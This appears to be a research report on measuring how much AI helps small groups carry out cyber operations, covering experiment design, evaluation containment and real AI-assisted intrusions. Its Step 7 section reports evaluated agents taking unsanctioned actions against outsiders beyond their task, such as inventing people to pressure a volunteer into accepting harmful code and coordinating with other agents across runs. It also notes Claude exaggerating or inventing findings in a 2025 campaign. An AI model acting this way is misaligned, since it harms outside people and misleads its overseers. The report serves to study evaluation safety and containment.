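Stage scores reduce the sample needed by less than one might expect. The calculation assumes that progress follows a bell curve and that a team succeeds if it gets past a certain point. Halving both success rates halves the uplift in percentage points but reduces it by only a third on that curve, and the smaller change is harder to detect. Stage scores are still worth collecting. So few people finished all three core tasks of the biology trial that the researchers would have had almost nothing to analyse without results for the individual steps.

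In the two-round design, each team works one round with opponents and one without, and has AI in both rounds or in neither. Comparing each team with itself removes some of the variation between strong and weak teams. The figures assume a modest correlation of 0.3 between a team's two results. Half of the teams should face opponents first, because people learn from the first round. The Tularosa researchers also switched conditions on the second day, partly to see whether participants who had been told about decoys still expected them without a second warning. If wariness persists, teams that face opponents first would carry it into their unopposed round, and this would show up as a difference between the two orders.

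The cheapest design is to record teams working without interruption, then play the recordings to opposing teams at the original speed. In the launch example, the opponents would see only the bookings, purchases and messages that a real rival could have seen. Each run then shows whether the team finished, and whether it finished before the opponents would have caught it. To give the teams a reason to hide their work, the organizers should tell them that opponents will review the recordings and that the teams' bonus depends on the outcome.

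Recordings also solve several earlier problems. Organizers can mix in as many blank recordings as they like, and they can show the same operation to opponents with and without AI to isolate the effect of the opponents' AI. They can also test next year's defenders on this year's operations. But showing ten recordings to 100 opposing teams still gives a sample of only ten operations, even if the detection rate for each is precise.

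The main drawback is that a recorded team can't respond to opposition. Nobody can block its plans, question its members or force it to start again, so the design measures detection but not recovery, where AI might help or hurt most. It would be sensible to use recordings first, then spend the remaining money on live opponents for fewer teams. If the live results clearly differ from the recorded ones, the teams' responses matter and relying on the recordings alone would be misleading.

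AI agents can also reduce the cost by playing opponents, suppliers and innocent teams. They can't play the control group, which has to show what people do without AI. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that the cost of an agent grows with how often it looks at the network and acts. Limiting this activity saves money but may weaken the agent, since AISI has found that raising the cap on computing power changes how capable agents appear. Researchers should keep an AI opponent's budget the same throughout the experiment and publish it.

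Building a realistic setting is expensive too. Ghanem suspects that few good cyber ranges exist because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. Sharing one setting among several research groups would spread the cost and make their results easier to compare, although later participants might have heard about the setting.

### Step 7: Weigh realism against containment

Current models can act as well as advise, so a realistic experiment can harm people outside it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges in July 2026. The institute had switched off the filters that block misuse and allowed internet access, because a human attacker would have it. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped all the runs within an hour.

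The investigation found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a real volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort, so 10 in 122 is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere.

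Agents targeted outsiders partly because of how the test was set up. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits. Nobody had told the agents not to target outsiders. But in other runs an agent targeted outsiders even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so clear instructions and solvable tasks would not have prevented every case.

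The incident also damaged the measurement because the runs were no longer independent. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind, so an earlier run could have contributed to a later success. Statistical formulas like the one in step 6 assume independence, so researchers who allow open internet access should check for anything one run leaves behind that later runs could use.

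AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which it published on 1 October, reports that AISI tightened internet access, began monitoring evaluations while they run and reconsidered how it designs them, and could then resume most of its work. Researchers now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which agents on its cyber ranges used to have by default. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), advises testers to limit agents' permissions, rehearse an emergency shutdown and not rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Newer models still need these precautions. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of the same kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

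These limits make tests less realistic and can bias measured uplift in either direction. An agent with no internet access can't download tools or contact anyone, so uplift may look too small. If the control group also loses internet access, it loses its main source of information, while the AI group still has everything the model learned in training, so uplift may look too large.

The Tularosa study offers a partial solution. Participants attacked the network from a laptop without internet access, which held tools and any publicly available material they had requested in advance. They looked things up on a separate online computer. In an uplift experiment, both groups could use an online computer, while the AI would have access only to the sealed system. People would carry information between the two by hand, which would slow the AI teams down but keep all contact with the outside world under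 human control. Consenting role-players could stand in for the suppliers, officials and journalists whom a team might want to persuade.

Researchers should also rehearse the whole setup in a sealed system and count the agents' attempts to go beyond the task. If agents still made such attempts at a rate of 10 in 122 runs, the chance of seeing none in 36 independent runs would be less than 5%. The figure of 36 is only a rough guide, since the rate depends on the model and the task.

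### What no design restores

Volunteers know they will go home at the end, as research ethics requires. The Tularosa participants were told to imagine that they belonged to a hostile hacking group, but nobody knows how well they managed it. Fear might lead conspirators to follow an AI's bad advice because it sounds certain, or to avoid typing their plans into any machine. Because fear could either raise or lower their dependence on AI, the direction of the error in measured uplift is unknown.

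The opponents' stakes are artificial too, because they only lose a game if they fail. A security service that expects a coup works nights, calls in favours and may arrest people on thin evidence. It can also wait for months, recruit a plotter's friend or invent a method that no organizer has thought of, while an opposing team must follow rules that protect the participants. Researchers can at least ask the opponents afterwards what they would have done without those rules. If any of those actions would have stopped a successful team, researchers should not count that success with confidence.

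## Checking experimental results against real operations

Experiments can't recreate real stakes, so their predictions need checking against operations that people carried out for their own reasons. In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, small groups with AI attacked a remarkable number of targets but often failed against well-protected ones. These cases can't measure uplift because nobody knows how well the same people would have done without AI.

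### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed customers using its Claude model to break into other organizations' networks. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

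Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. That share doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't show how long the operation would have taken without AI. If people needed as long as before for the other 10–20%, the bottleneck formula implies that AI cut their labour by a factor of five to ten at most. The real saving was probably smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. Some of its work may also have been searching that nobody would have done by hand.

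If "a handful" means three to five, the group got into 10–17% of its targets. Test results from the same period look better. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports AISI's finding that AI models' success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from about 10% to 50% in two years, but warns against reading such scores as the probability of a real incident. A test task is short and has a known solution, while a real intrusion takes many steps and may have no solution. Three tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, would all succeed 12.5% of the time, which is within the range of the field result, but many other combinations would be too.

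Anthropic detected the attackers because they kept up the activity for so long. It then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banning accounts. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so its report leaves out any work done with other tools. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) says that independent researchers disputed the disclosure because it contained no technical traces that they could look for themselves.

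### Intrusions in 2026

Three later operations are better documented, partly because outsiders recovered the attackers' own files in two of them. Check Point Research describes a breach of Mexican government agencies, and *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, examines the same campaign's attack on a water utility. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reports a worldwide attack on firewalls, the devices that control access to a network. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the attacks on AI companies.

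| Operation | Who | What worked | What failed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026 | One person or a small group | Stole data from nine agencies | Reaching a water utility's industrial controls | Researchers recovered files from the attackers' servers |
| Firewalls in over 55 countries, January to February 2026 | One person or a small group of low to medium skill | Took over more than 600 devices | Most attempts on anything but the easiest targets | The attackers left their files on a public server |
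| AI companies, by August 2026 | A Russian-speaking criminal actor | Stole an AI vendor's access keys | Getting an unreleased Claude model | Anthropic's investigators found it |

The Mexican case is the most striking for anyone interested in small teams. Check Point Research counts 1,088 instructions from the attacker, which led the AI to carry out 5,317 commands. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports 195 million stolen identities, which is more than Mexico's population, so the records must include duplicates or people who have died. Check Point Research says there was a single operator, while Live Science reports a small group. If there were four attackers instead of one, the output per person would be three quarters lower, so even a well-documented case gives only a rough figure for what each attacker achieved.

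Range results from the time would not have predicted this breach, because the best model before Mythos Preview completed on average only half of the steps in The Last Ones. But a person was steering the AI in Mexico, and attackers can look for weak networks instead of taking the one an evaluator gives them. The failure at the water utility fits the tests better, since no model had yet completed AISI's range with industrial control systems. However, this is only one failure, and a stronger model might have succeeded.

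Attackers who can choose their targets can look powerful with only modest ability. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into any one network. Across 100 independent networks, the attacker can expect five successes and has a 99% chance of at least one. A group that has to get into one particular ministry still has a 5% chance. Seizing a government is closer to the second situation, as was the attempt to get an unreleased Claude model, in which the attackers tried more than a dozen routes and all failed. Anthropic is reporting on its own defences, and a company has better records of the attempts it blocked than of any it missed.

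AWS found that the AI gave the firewall attackers technically accurate plans, but they struggled when a network differed from the plan and usually moved on to an easier target. This supports the assumption that people still have to solve novel problems themselves. However, Anthropic describes a more skilled group, with apparent links to the Russian state, that used AI to recover quickly whenever security products recognized its software. Opposition may therefore reduce uplift for beginners and increase it for professionals, which an experiment could test by recruiting both.

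*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. Only 54, or 6.5%, used AI to move from machine to machine inside a network, which is a large part of what ranges test. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

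Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse that Anthropic reported up to August 2026 involved its Mythos or Fable models. There are therefore no real attacks yet to compare with the range results for Mythos Preview.

### The Maven headcount claim

A well-known claim that AI lets a few people do the work of thousands comes from the US Army. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System and about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Maven combines images and other sensor data, uses AI to point out possible targets, and passes proposed strikes up the chain of command for approval.

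The 2003 cell worked in a war, while the Corps worked in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. These began with simple simulations and progressed to live fire at practice targets, which don't hide or shoot back. Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project and watched one development exercise. The report is about how the Army built the system, and it gives no performance figures that would let a reader check whether the Corps matched the cell.

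The 2003 headcount also seems to include supporting staff, while the figure of 20 covers only the cell. At least 21 companies worked on Maven, and soldiers could call on the developers when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate. If, hypothetically, another 180 people supported the 20, the ratio would be 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. Communications and satellites also improved over those two decades, so part of the gain since 2003 came from other technology. The Army could measure uplift directly by having similar cells run the same exercise with and without Maven's AI.

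The claim also leaves out accuracy. According to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts, and it did worse outside deserts. People review what the software finds, but the faster they work, the less carefully they can check. Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 had to do this, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

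*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that American forces have since used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. This is good evidence that the system works outside exercises. But the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, munitions and target lists prepared in advance, and it doesn't measure how many people did the work or how often they hit the wrong target. CSIS also repeats the claim about 20 people, but it quotes the 2024 report, so this is not independent confirmation.

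Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later. It has spread through a very large organization rather than replacing it with a small team. Even if the claim about 20 people is right, it covers only the people who choose targets. Other people still had to supply, fly and guard the aircraft.

### Defensive tests on real systems

Governments can test AI on their own systems more openly than on anyone else's. For a month in 2026, teams from nine British government organizations used frontier models to look for weaknesses in government software. They reported 407 findings, including critical ones that they have since fixed, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The models cost £13,000 to run, about £32 per finding, not counting the cost of the staff who checked the results. The 407 findings include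 weaknesses that departments already knew about and had protected in other ways.

The centre set up the project because a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model can find and fix real faults. The teams worked on real software, but they scanned source code the government had already published. The models didn't have to break into a running service, and no defender was trying to stop them.

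AISI's exercise on its own research platform came closer to a live attack, because the test copy had the same detection systems as the original. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how one model linked five steps into a working attack for less than £150. A basic commercial alerting system detected nothing, while a more advanced one flagged some of the activity. Counting the alerts at each step would have provided the risk per step used in the detection calculation.

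Checking was a bottleneck in both exercises. At AISI, having a model read source code took the most staff time because experienced engineers had to separate serious faults from false alarms, though it had looked like the cheapest method. A laboratory test that counts only how many faults a model reports would leave out this work and overstate the uplift.

Defensive projects can have a control group, which is impossible with real attackers. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre plans to extend its project to more departments. If it chose at random which departments went first, it could compare the faults they found and fixed with those found and fixed by departments still waiting.

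### Operations that nobody sees

Every operation in Check Point Research's digest was discovered through the attacker's mistakes or an AI provider's monitoring, not through the victim's security. The digest therefore probably misses careful attackers who run their own models. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this could matter. It assumes that half of the careless operations and one in twenty of the careful ones are discovered.

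| | Careless attackers | Careful attackers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Successes | 16 (20%) | 16 (80%) | 32 (32%) |
| Operations that come to light | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| Successes among those | 8 | 0.8 | 8.8 (21%) |

An analyst who saw only the known cases would put the success rate at 21% instead of 32%, and would know about just over a quarter of the successes. Known cases can also overstate the success rate, because victims are more likely to report a break-in than a failed attempt and companies prefer to publish notable cases. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report are not typical misuse.

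Even a complete record of AI-assisted operations wouldn't be enough to measure uplift, because those operations would have to be compared with similar ones that didn't use AI. Anthropic defines uplift as the extra harm that AI makes possible, and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an attack, but its analysts have to imagine what the attackers would have managed without AI. Investigators also can't always tell whether an operation used AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that incident reports rarely allow investigators to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. If some attackers hide their use of AI, their operations end up in the comparison group and blur the difference between the groups, as control participants who secretly use AI do in an experiment.

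Comparing independent sources could give a rough idea of how many operations remain hidden. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations, by checking how many animals from one round of captures turn up in a second. Suppose AI providers know of 40 operations, security companies know of 30, and six appear on both lists. The providers have then found a fifth of the security companies' cases, which suggests that they have found about a fifth of all operations, or 40 out of 200. Careless attackers are more likely to appear on both lists, so the true total would probably be higher.

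### Forecasts registered in advance

The outcomes of some registered forecasts are already known. In May 2023, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), two users of the forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether, before 2025, a G20 country would have an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion that was widely blamed on an AI cyberattack. The 84 forecasters put the chance at about 1%, and it did not happen.

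One correct "no" is weak evidence of the forecasters' skill, because a forecast of 10% would have looked almost as good as the 1% forecast. Favouring the 1% forecast over the 10% one by 20 to 1 would take about 32 independent questions, all ending in "no". Questions about common events, such as the number of reported intrusions, are more informative than questions about disasters.

Which cases count also depends on the wording of the forecasting question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked about critical infrastructure in G20 countries up to 1 July 2026. The Mexican breach took place almost entirely within that period, in a G20 country, but the attackers stole data instead of disrupting services, and nobody has identified them. A forecaster could therefore answer the question correctly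 without anticipating the breach, one of the year's most important cases.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's test scores. The median forecast for 2025 was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave probabilities of only 7% to 20% to the scores that AI reached on three benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Someone who underestimates AI's scores may still predict its harms correctly, because predicting how much harm follows from a given score is a separate judgement.

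*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asks experts to turn benchmark scores into explicit estimates of risk. Suitable experts were so scarce that the researchers consulted people about only one type of attack and used language models in their place for the rest. The resulting estimates are uncertain but specific enough that real events could contradict them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers questions closer to a seizure of power, including whether any of the ten largest economies will become less democratic.

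A modest check would compare one test result with one kind of real incident. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest range in every run. If that result holds in real operations, break-ins at well-protected organizations should become more common once attackers can use models of that strength without safeguards. Researchers could register a forecast of what share of the next 50 AI-assisted intrusions reported by a fixed list of sources will be at well-protected organizations. They would need to define "well-protected" beforehand and have people who don't know the forecast classify the cases. With 50 cases, a share of 20% would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, so the check could detect a large change but not a small one. The 50 AI-assisted intrusions reported before the forecast would serve as a baseline, provided the sources don't change how they look for attacks.
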